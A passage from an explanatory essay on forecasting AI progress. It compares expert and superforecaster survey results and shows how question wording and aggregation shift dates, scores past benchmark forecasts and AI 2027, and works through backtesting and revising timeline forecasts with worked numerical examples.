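The economists' figure is the easiest to misread, because respondents chose the scenario that best fitted their expectations overall. In the "moderate" scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. According to Futurism, this scenario also includes high-quality novels, and economists gave it 47%. They gave 14% to the "rapid" scenario, in which AI writes books that could win a Pulitzer Prize and negotiates the book contracts. Someone who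 expects excellent AI novels but clumsy robots might well choose "slow". The combined 61% is therefore not the chance of a high-quality AI novel by 2030, which nobody can work out from the survey.

A forecaster who chose the "slow" scenario for 2030 may have expected more progress than the name suggests, at least for software, because in that scenario AI handles half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents were already completing 35% of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided.

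### Telling disagreement from different definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey lets readers compare the dates one group gives for different questions, where any difference comes from the questions. It also lets them compare the dates that different groups give for the same question, where a difference means the groups disagree about AI, or at least about how to read the evidence.

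Median forecasts for eight-hour software tasks range from 2028 to 2037, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. The survey also asked how long the longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. The record at the time of the survey was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. That is 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or one every seven months. At the same pace, another 1.2 doublings would bring the horizon to eight hours in about September 2027. The experts' median date for eight hours is 2030, which implies a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three years after 2026.

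So the experts' medians imply growth close to METR's original trend for eight months and then a sharp slowdown. Medians from separate questions need not fit together, since a different person can be in the middle each time, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this large. The superforecasters' medians of 3.5 hours and 2028 also imply a slowdown after 2026, but a much milder one.

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results while the survey was still running. The model's 80% time horizon was about four hours, one doubling short of eight, and exceeded all three groups' median forecasts for the end of the year.

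The experts' and superforecasters' dates for the broader threshold are only three years apart, but each group puts about 20 years between the two thresholds. Both groups evidently think much progress separates doing long software tasks from outperforming strong professionals in every office job. Lifland and colleagues think the second could follow quickly, because they expect AI to take over AI research and speed it up. More data on software tasks will only partly settle this disagreement, because it is about what happens after the current trend reaches AI research.

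Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the field in general. Different definitions explain some of the disagreement, but people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, still forecast very different dates. Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within their groups than between them. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists the average probability of the slow scenario as 39% for economists, 38% for AI experts, 45% for superforecasters and 41% for the public. Karger and colleagues attributed most of the experts' disagreement about the economy in 2050 to different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less to different views of how soon such AI would exist.

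Close agreement between methods can also mislead. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several quantities, including the share of research that AI does at Anthropic and employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them. Their dates for an SAR range from February 2027 to mid-2028, which is narrow for such different calculations. But most of these methods use Anthropic's data or METR's assessment of the company. If that evidence overstates the speed-up from AI, nearly all of the dates are too early.

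### How much the wording changes the answer

The AI Impacts surveys are the best evidence on how wording affects forecasts because each has used nearly identical questions. Their questions cover two milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both concern feasibility, not adoption.

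The first survey appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the third. These are the years by which the combined forecast reached 50%:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
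| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ. Before answering the occupation question, respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have been thinking of adoption, despite instructions not to.

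A smaller change of wording also mattered. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the combined forecast from the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, compared with 34 years for the second group. This difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the overall forecast between 2022 and 2023. The shift is still real, because AI Impacts gives the two versions equal weight, and even the 34-year forecast was shorter than the previous overall forecast of 37 years.

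The method of combining answers also affects the date. Each respondent gives only three points, so AI Impacts fits a curve to each set and averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement. Suppose three researchers see a 50% chance after 10, 20 and 200 years, and each thinks the yearly chance stays constant. The middle researcher's date is 20 years away, but the average of the three curves reaches 50% only after about 25 years, because the most sceptical researcher's curve rises so slowly.

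*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers from the 2016 survey moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076 when asked again in 2019. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 13-year move between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which had roughly 700 and 2,778 participants. A low response rate is a bigger worry for the 2024 survey. Portfolio reports that about 10% of those invited replied, and that people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

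The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts what share of panelists would eventually say that the world in 2030 most resembled a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, it later corrected the wording after criticism. The predicted share of panelists can differ widely from the probability of rapid progress, since an expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is also sure that most of the panel won't.

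### Essays, songs and novels

AI Impacts also asks about thresholds for the work itself, and three of them concern writing or music:

| Milestone | 50% date in 2016 | 50% date in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An essay for a high-school history class that would get a high grade and pass a plagiarism detector | 2026 | 2033 at the latest |
| A song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift | about 2027 | 2028 at the latest |
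| A novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2049 | 2033 at the latest |

The 2023 limits for the essay and the novel are inferred from Grace and colleagues' list of tasks that researchers expected to take longer than ten years. Neither is on the list, so researchers expected both within ten years. (The number of tasks on the list is given as four in one sentence of the paper, but six are named in another.) The date for the novel therefore moved at least 16 years earlier, while the date for the song changed only slightly.

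Most of the change in the forecast for the novel probably happened before the 2022 survey. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. The HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier over the same period, so researchers changed their forecasts for AI in general much more than their forecasts for specific tasks.

AI has almost certainly met the essay threshold. ChatGPT could write a good school essay by early 2023 at the latest, about three years before the date researchers predicted in 2016. New AI text usually passes plagiarism detectors, which look for text copied from existing sources. Many AI essays would still fail an AI detector such as Pangram, so if the question had required passing one, the threshold might still be unmet.

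It is arguable whether AI has achieved the song task. In April 2023 a song with AI-generated imitations of Drake's and The Weeknd's voices spread widely online, but a person had written it. Under the survey's definition, a task is feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to. This is hard to check for the song task because a capable lab may have no reason to try, and nobody is likely to run a test with experienced listeners unprompted.

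The evidence on the novel forecast is mixed. AI can write short fiction fairly well, but the AI-written book that Mark Lawrence read was repetitive. The forecast's wording allows a short story, but the bestseller list ranks books by sales, and a famous author could reach it with an AI-written novel because of their name. An AI-written book on the list wouldn't settle the question unless readers had bought it for the text.

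Grace and colleagues kept every task from the first survey, whether or not they thought AI could already do it. Some respondents may have given a future date for a task AI could already do because they were asked for one. Forecasters who use these surveys should therefore check whether AI can already do each task before interpreting its date.

### How past forecasts scored

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks from professional forecasters. He compared them with the best published results in June 2022:

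| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising human actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to cause mistakes | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The first miss is one of the largest on record for a single-year forecast. The last forecast predicted faster progress than occurred. By mid-2023, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt found that his forecasts and those of Metaculus were the most accurate in this second round, ahead of those from the experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

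The institute has since scored that tournament itself, looking at four AI questions: the scores on MATH, MMLU and a reading-comprehension test, and whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% probability, and AI experts 24.6%. For the gold medal, which AI systems reached in July 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3% and AI experts 8.6%. The same people had expected faster progress than occurred on green hydrogen and on removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't cautious about technology in general.

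More recent forecasts of benchmarks have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast was mostly right on five benchmarks related to AI research. Most of these forecasters belonged to a group that expects very fast progress, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their accuracy over one year gives some support to their longer-range views, but it is weak evidence that the pace will hold for five years.

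The best test of forecasts from training compute is David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), written at Epoch AI. Owen fitted curves to the scores of smaller models and used them to predict the scores of models with ten times the compute. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, the average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score and 18 points for single tasks. Single tasks are harder to predict because some improve suddenly and others hardly at all, and these errors partly cancel in an average. A forecaster interested in one kind of work should therefore expect errors closer to 18 points than to 6, even when the trend across many tasks is smooth.

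AI 2027 is the best-documented example of a forecast that was too fast, at least at first. In February 2026, its authors estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace on average. According to Second Thoughts, the speed-up AI gave programmers was only 17% of what the scenario predicted, while AI companies' revenue was at 80%. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised the average.

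AI Futures Project thinks the 17% may be too harsh. It explains in a comment that the scenario came out before METR published its experiment in which experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it. The scenario therefore started from too high an estimate for early 2025, and programmers reached that level only near the end of the year. Much of the miss came from this starting estimate, and the growth that followed was less disappointing than the comparison suggests.

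Since then, revenue has exceeded the scenario's prediction. Lifland and colleagues also calculate that, if METR is right about Anthropic, AI is now speeding up research as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. So the scenario, which was too fast on one measure in one year, was too slow on another the next year.

In older surveys, researchers predicted progress in physical work too early. In 2016, they expected that by about 2022 a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee. In 2023, researchers still expected robots to reach that level within the next ten years.

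The GDPval trend lines and the plateau forecast of February 2026 were wrong in the other direction. On tests of text, code and mathematics, forecasts based on judgement and on simple extrapolation have both been too low more often than too high. Forecasts about robots and about how much AI helps working programmers have more often been too high. A forecaster who corrects for past errors should therefore use errors from forecasts about the same kind of work.

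### Running a backtest

A backtest shows how well a method would have done if someone had used it in the past. It has five steps:

1. **Go back to a past date and hide everything after it.** That includes later corrections. A test of what someone could have predicted in September 2025 has to use METR's figure of 138 minutes for GPT-5, and not the later one of 214.
2. **Fit the method to what remains and forecast a fixed distance ahead**, with an interval.
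3. **Move the date forward and repeat** until no outcomes are left.
4. **Make the same forecasts with two simple rivals.** One assumes no change, and the other extends a straight line.
5. **Compare the average errors, and count how often the intervals held the outcome.**

Suppose an index, measured every six months from mid-2022, reads 100, 104, 107, 112, 118, 127, 134 and 141. A forecaster wants to test a simple method that assumes the coming year's gain will equal the past year's. A straight-line forecast instead uses all the results up to the forecast date.

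| Forecast made | Result a year later | No change | Straight line | Past year's gain repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 127 | 112 | 119 | 120 |
| Mid-2024 | 134 | 118 | 126 | 129 |
| End of 2024 | 141 | 127 | 135 | 142 |
| Average error | | 15.0 | 7.4 | 4.3 |

The method's average error is 4.3 points, lower than that of either method it is compared with. The comparison matters because even a useless method would have a small error on an index that hardly moves. The straight-line forecast is too low every time because the index sped up, and the line is also fitted to older results, from when the index rose more slowly. On an index that rose steadily with a lot of noise, the straight line would probably be more accurate than the method, because it averages the noise out.

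Three forecasts are far too few to check the intervals. If a forecaster's 80% intervals are accurate, an average of eight outcomes in ten will fall inside them. With ten independent forecasts, six or fewer would fall inside 12% of the time by luck, so a count of six isn't strong evidence against the intervals. Five or fewer would happen only about 3% of the time, so a count of five suggests that the intervals are too narrow.

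Forecasts of AI progress are seldom independent. The forecasts in the table overlap, so one burst of progress affects several rows. Different benchmarks share the same models, and a strong new model raises most of them together. If the errors on n benchmarks have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 20 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20 / 10.5, or about two. Twenty successful forecasts for 2025 could be little more than two pieces of evidence that the method works.

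The choice of benchmarks can make a forecasting method look more accurate than it is. Testers keep running the benchmarks on which models improve, and stop publishing results for those that remain too hard or turn out to be faulty. Suppose a forecaster in 2023 had predicted a gain of 10 points on each of 30 benchmarks. Models then gained 10 points on 20 of them, which became well known, and nothing on the other ten, for which testers stopped publishing results. A backtest on the 20 well-known benchmarks would find no error, although the average gain across all 30 was only 6.7 points. The remedy is to choose the benchmarks from a list that existed at the starting date and to report missing results as missing instead of leaving those benchmarks out.

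Leaving out unresolved questions creates the opposite bias. A forecast is known to be too slow as soon as the event happens ahead of its date, but it can't be known to be too fast until that date has passed. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years. The forecasts for those 20 can now be judged too slow or too fast, and if the dates were well calibrated, at least half of the 20 milestones should have been met. The forecasts for the other 12, which include the bestselling novel, can so far only be shown to be too slow. A tally of all milestones met so far would therefore make the researchers look more pessimistic than they were.

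If a forecaster tries ten curves and reports the one with the smallest backtest error, that error is no longer a fair test of how well the curve predicts new outcomes. It helps to choose the curve using only the earlier dates and to save the last few outcomes for a single final test.

### Revising a forecast

If nothing surprising happens, the forecast date should stay the same while the time remaining gets shorter. A new result should move the date only if it differs from what the forecaster expected, and then by less than the full difference would imply, because some of that difference is measurement error.

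The forecaster needs three rough numbers to work out the size of that part. Suppose they expect time horizons to double three times a year, with a typical error of 0.6 doublings a year. Their estimate of last year's level has a typical error of 0.3 doublings, and a new measurement has a typical error of 0.9 doublings, about the size of METR's uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6. They would expect their threshold to be nine doublings away by now, or 36 months at three doublings a year.

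The new result is then one doubling higher than expected. The variances of independent errors add, so the total variance is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.9² = 1.26. The slope accounts for 0.36 / 1.26, or 29%, of this, and today's level, which depends on both the slope and last year's level, accounts for 0.45 / 1.26, or 36%. The forecaster therefore raises the slope from 3 to 3.29 doublings a year and today's level by 0.36 doublings. The threshold is now 8.64 doublings away, which would take 8.64 / 3.29 = 2.63 years, or just under 32 months.

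A result twice as high as expected brings the forecast date forward by four to five months. Taken at face value, the result would imply four doublings a year with eight left to go, or 24 months, which would bring the date forward by a full year. The more precise the measurement, the closer the right adjustment is to a year. A second measure with independent errors would also justify a larger adjustment.

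AI Futures Project has published its revisions often enough for outsiders to judge them:

- In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model, largely because it expected less help from AI before that point.
- In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
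- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their forecasts slightly after adding two new measures, companies' revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers.
- In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland moved his median for an SAR from about 2030 to 2027.

A shorter doubling time explains roughly ten months of the April revision, which moved the forecast by about a year and a half. The group had cut its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, so if coding automation was 46 months away at the old pace, it is about 36 months away at the new one. The rest of the revision must come from other evidence or from the way the model lets AI speed up research.

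The November revision is harder to defend in full. Lifland and colleagues took METR's assessment to mean that AI by itself makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, fewer than 4% of runs had reached a speed-up of that size by November. They kept only those runs and got a median of February 2027, but the runs may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later.

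The 1.7 is uncertain. METR's central figures give about this value if AI accounts for 80% of the doubling in pace on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. At the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3 times the old pace, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4. If AI accounts for only half of the doubling, which is the most that Tadepalli's objection suggests, the result is 1.4. A speed-up of 1.2 would call for a much smaller revision than one of 1.7, so a forecaster should average over these cases instead of adopting the middle one. The forecast date would still be earlier than before, though probably not by three years on this evidence alone.

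Zvi instead complains that many people revised too late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster progress for months, so he thinks METR's report should have surprised few people who were paying attention. Whether that is fair depends on how much weight someone gives to companies' statements about themselves. But his complaint suggests a useful test of forecasters, which is whether they can predict the direction of their own next revision. Good forecasters can't, because if they expected to move the date earlier, they would already have done so. In December AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in April it moved them earlier, as one would hope. The AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, have moved the date for HLMI earlier three times in a row.

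This test requires a written record. Before each major model comes out, the forecaster can write down the expected result and an 80% interval for two or three measures, and the date that each possible result would imply. If eight of the next ten results are above the middle of their intervals, the slope is probably too low, even if no single result was surprising enough to change it.
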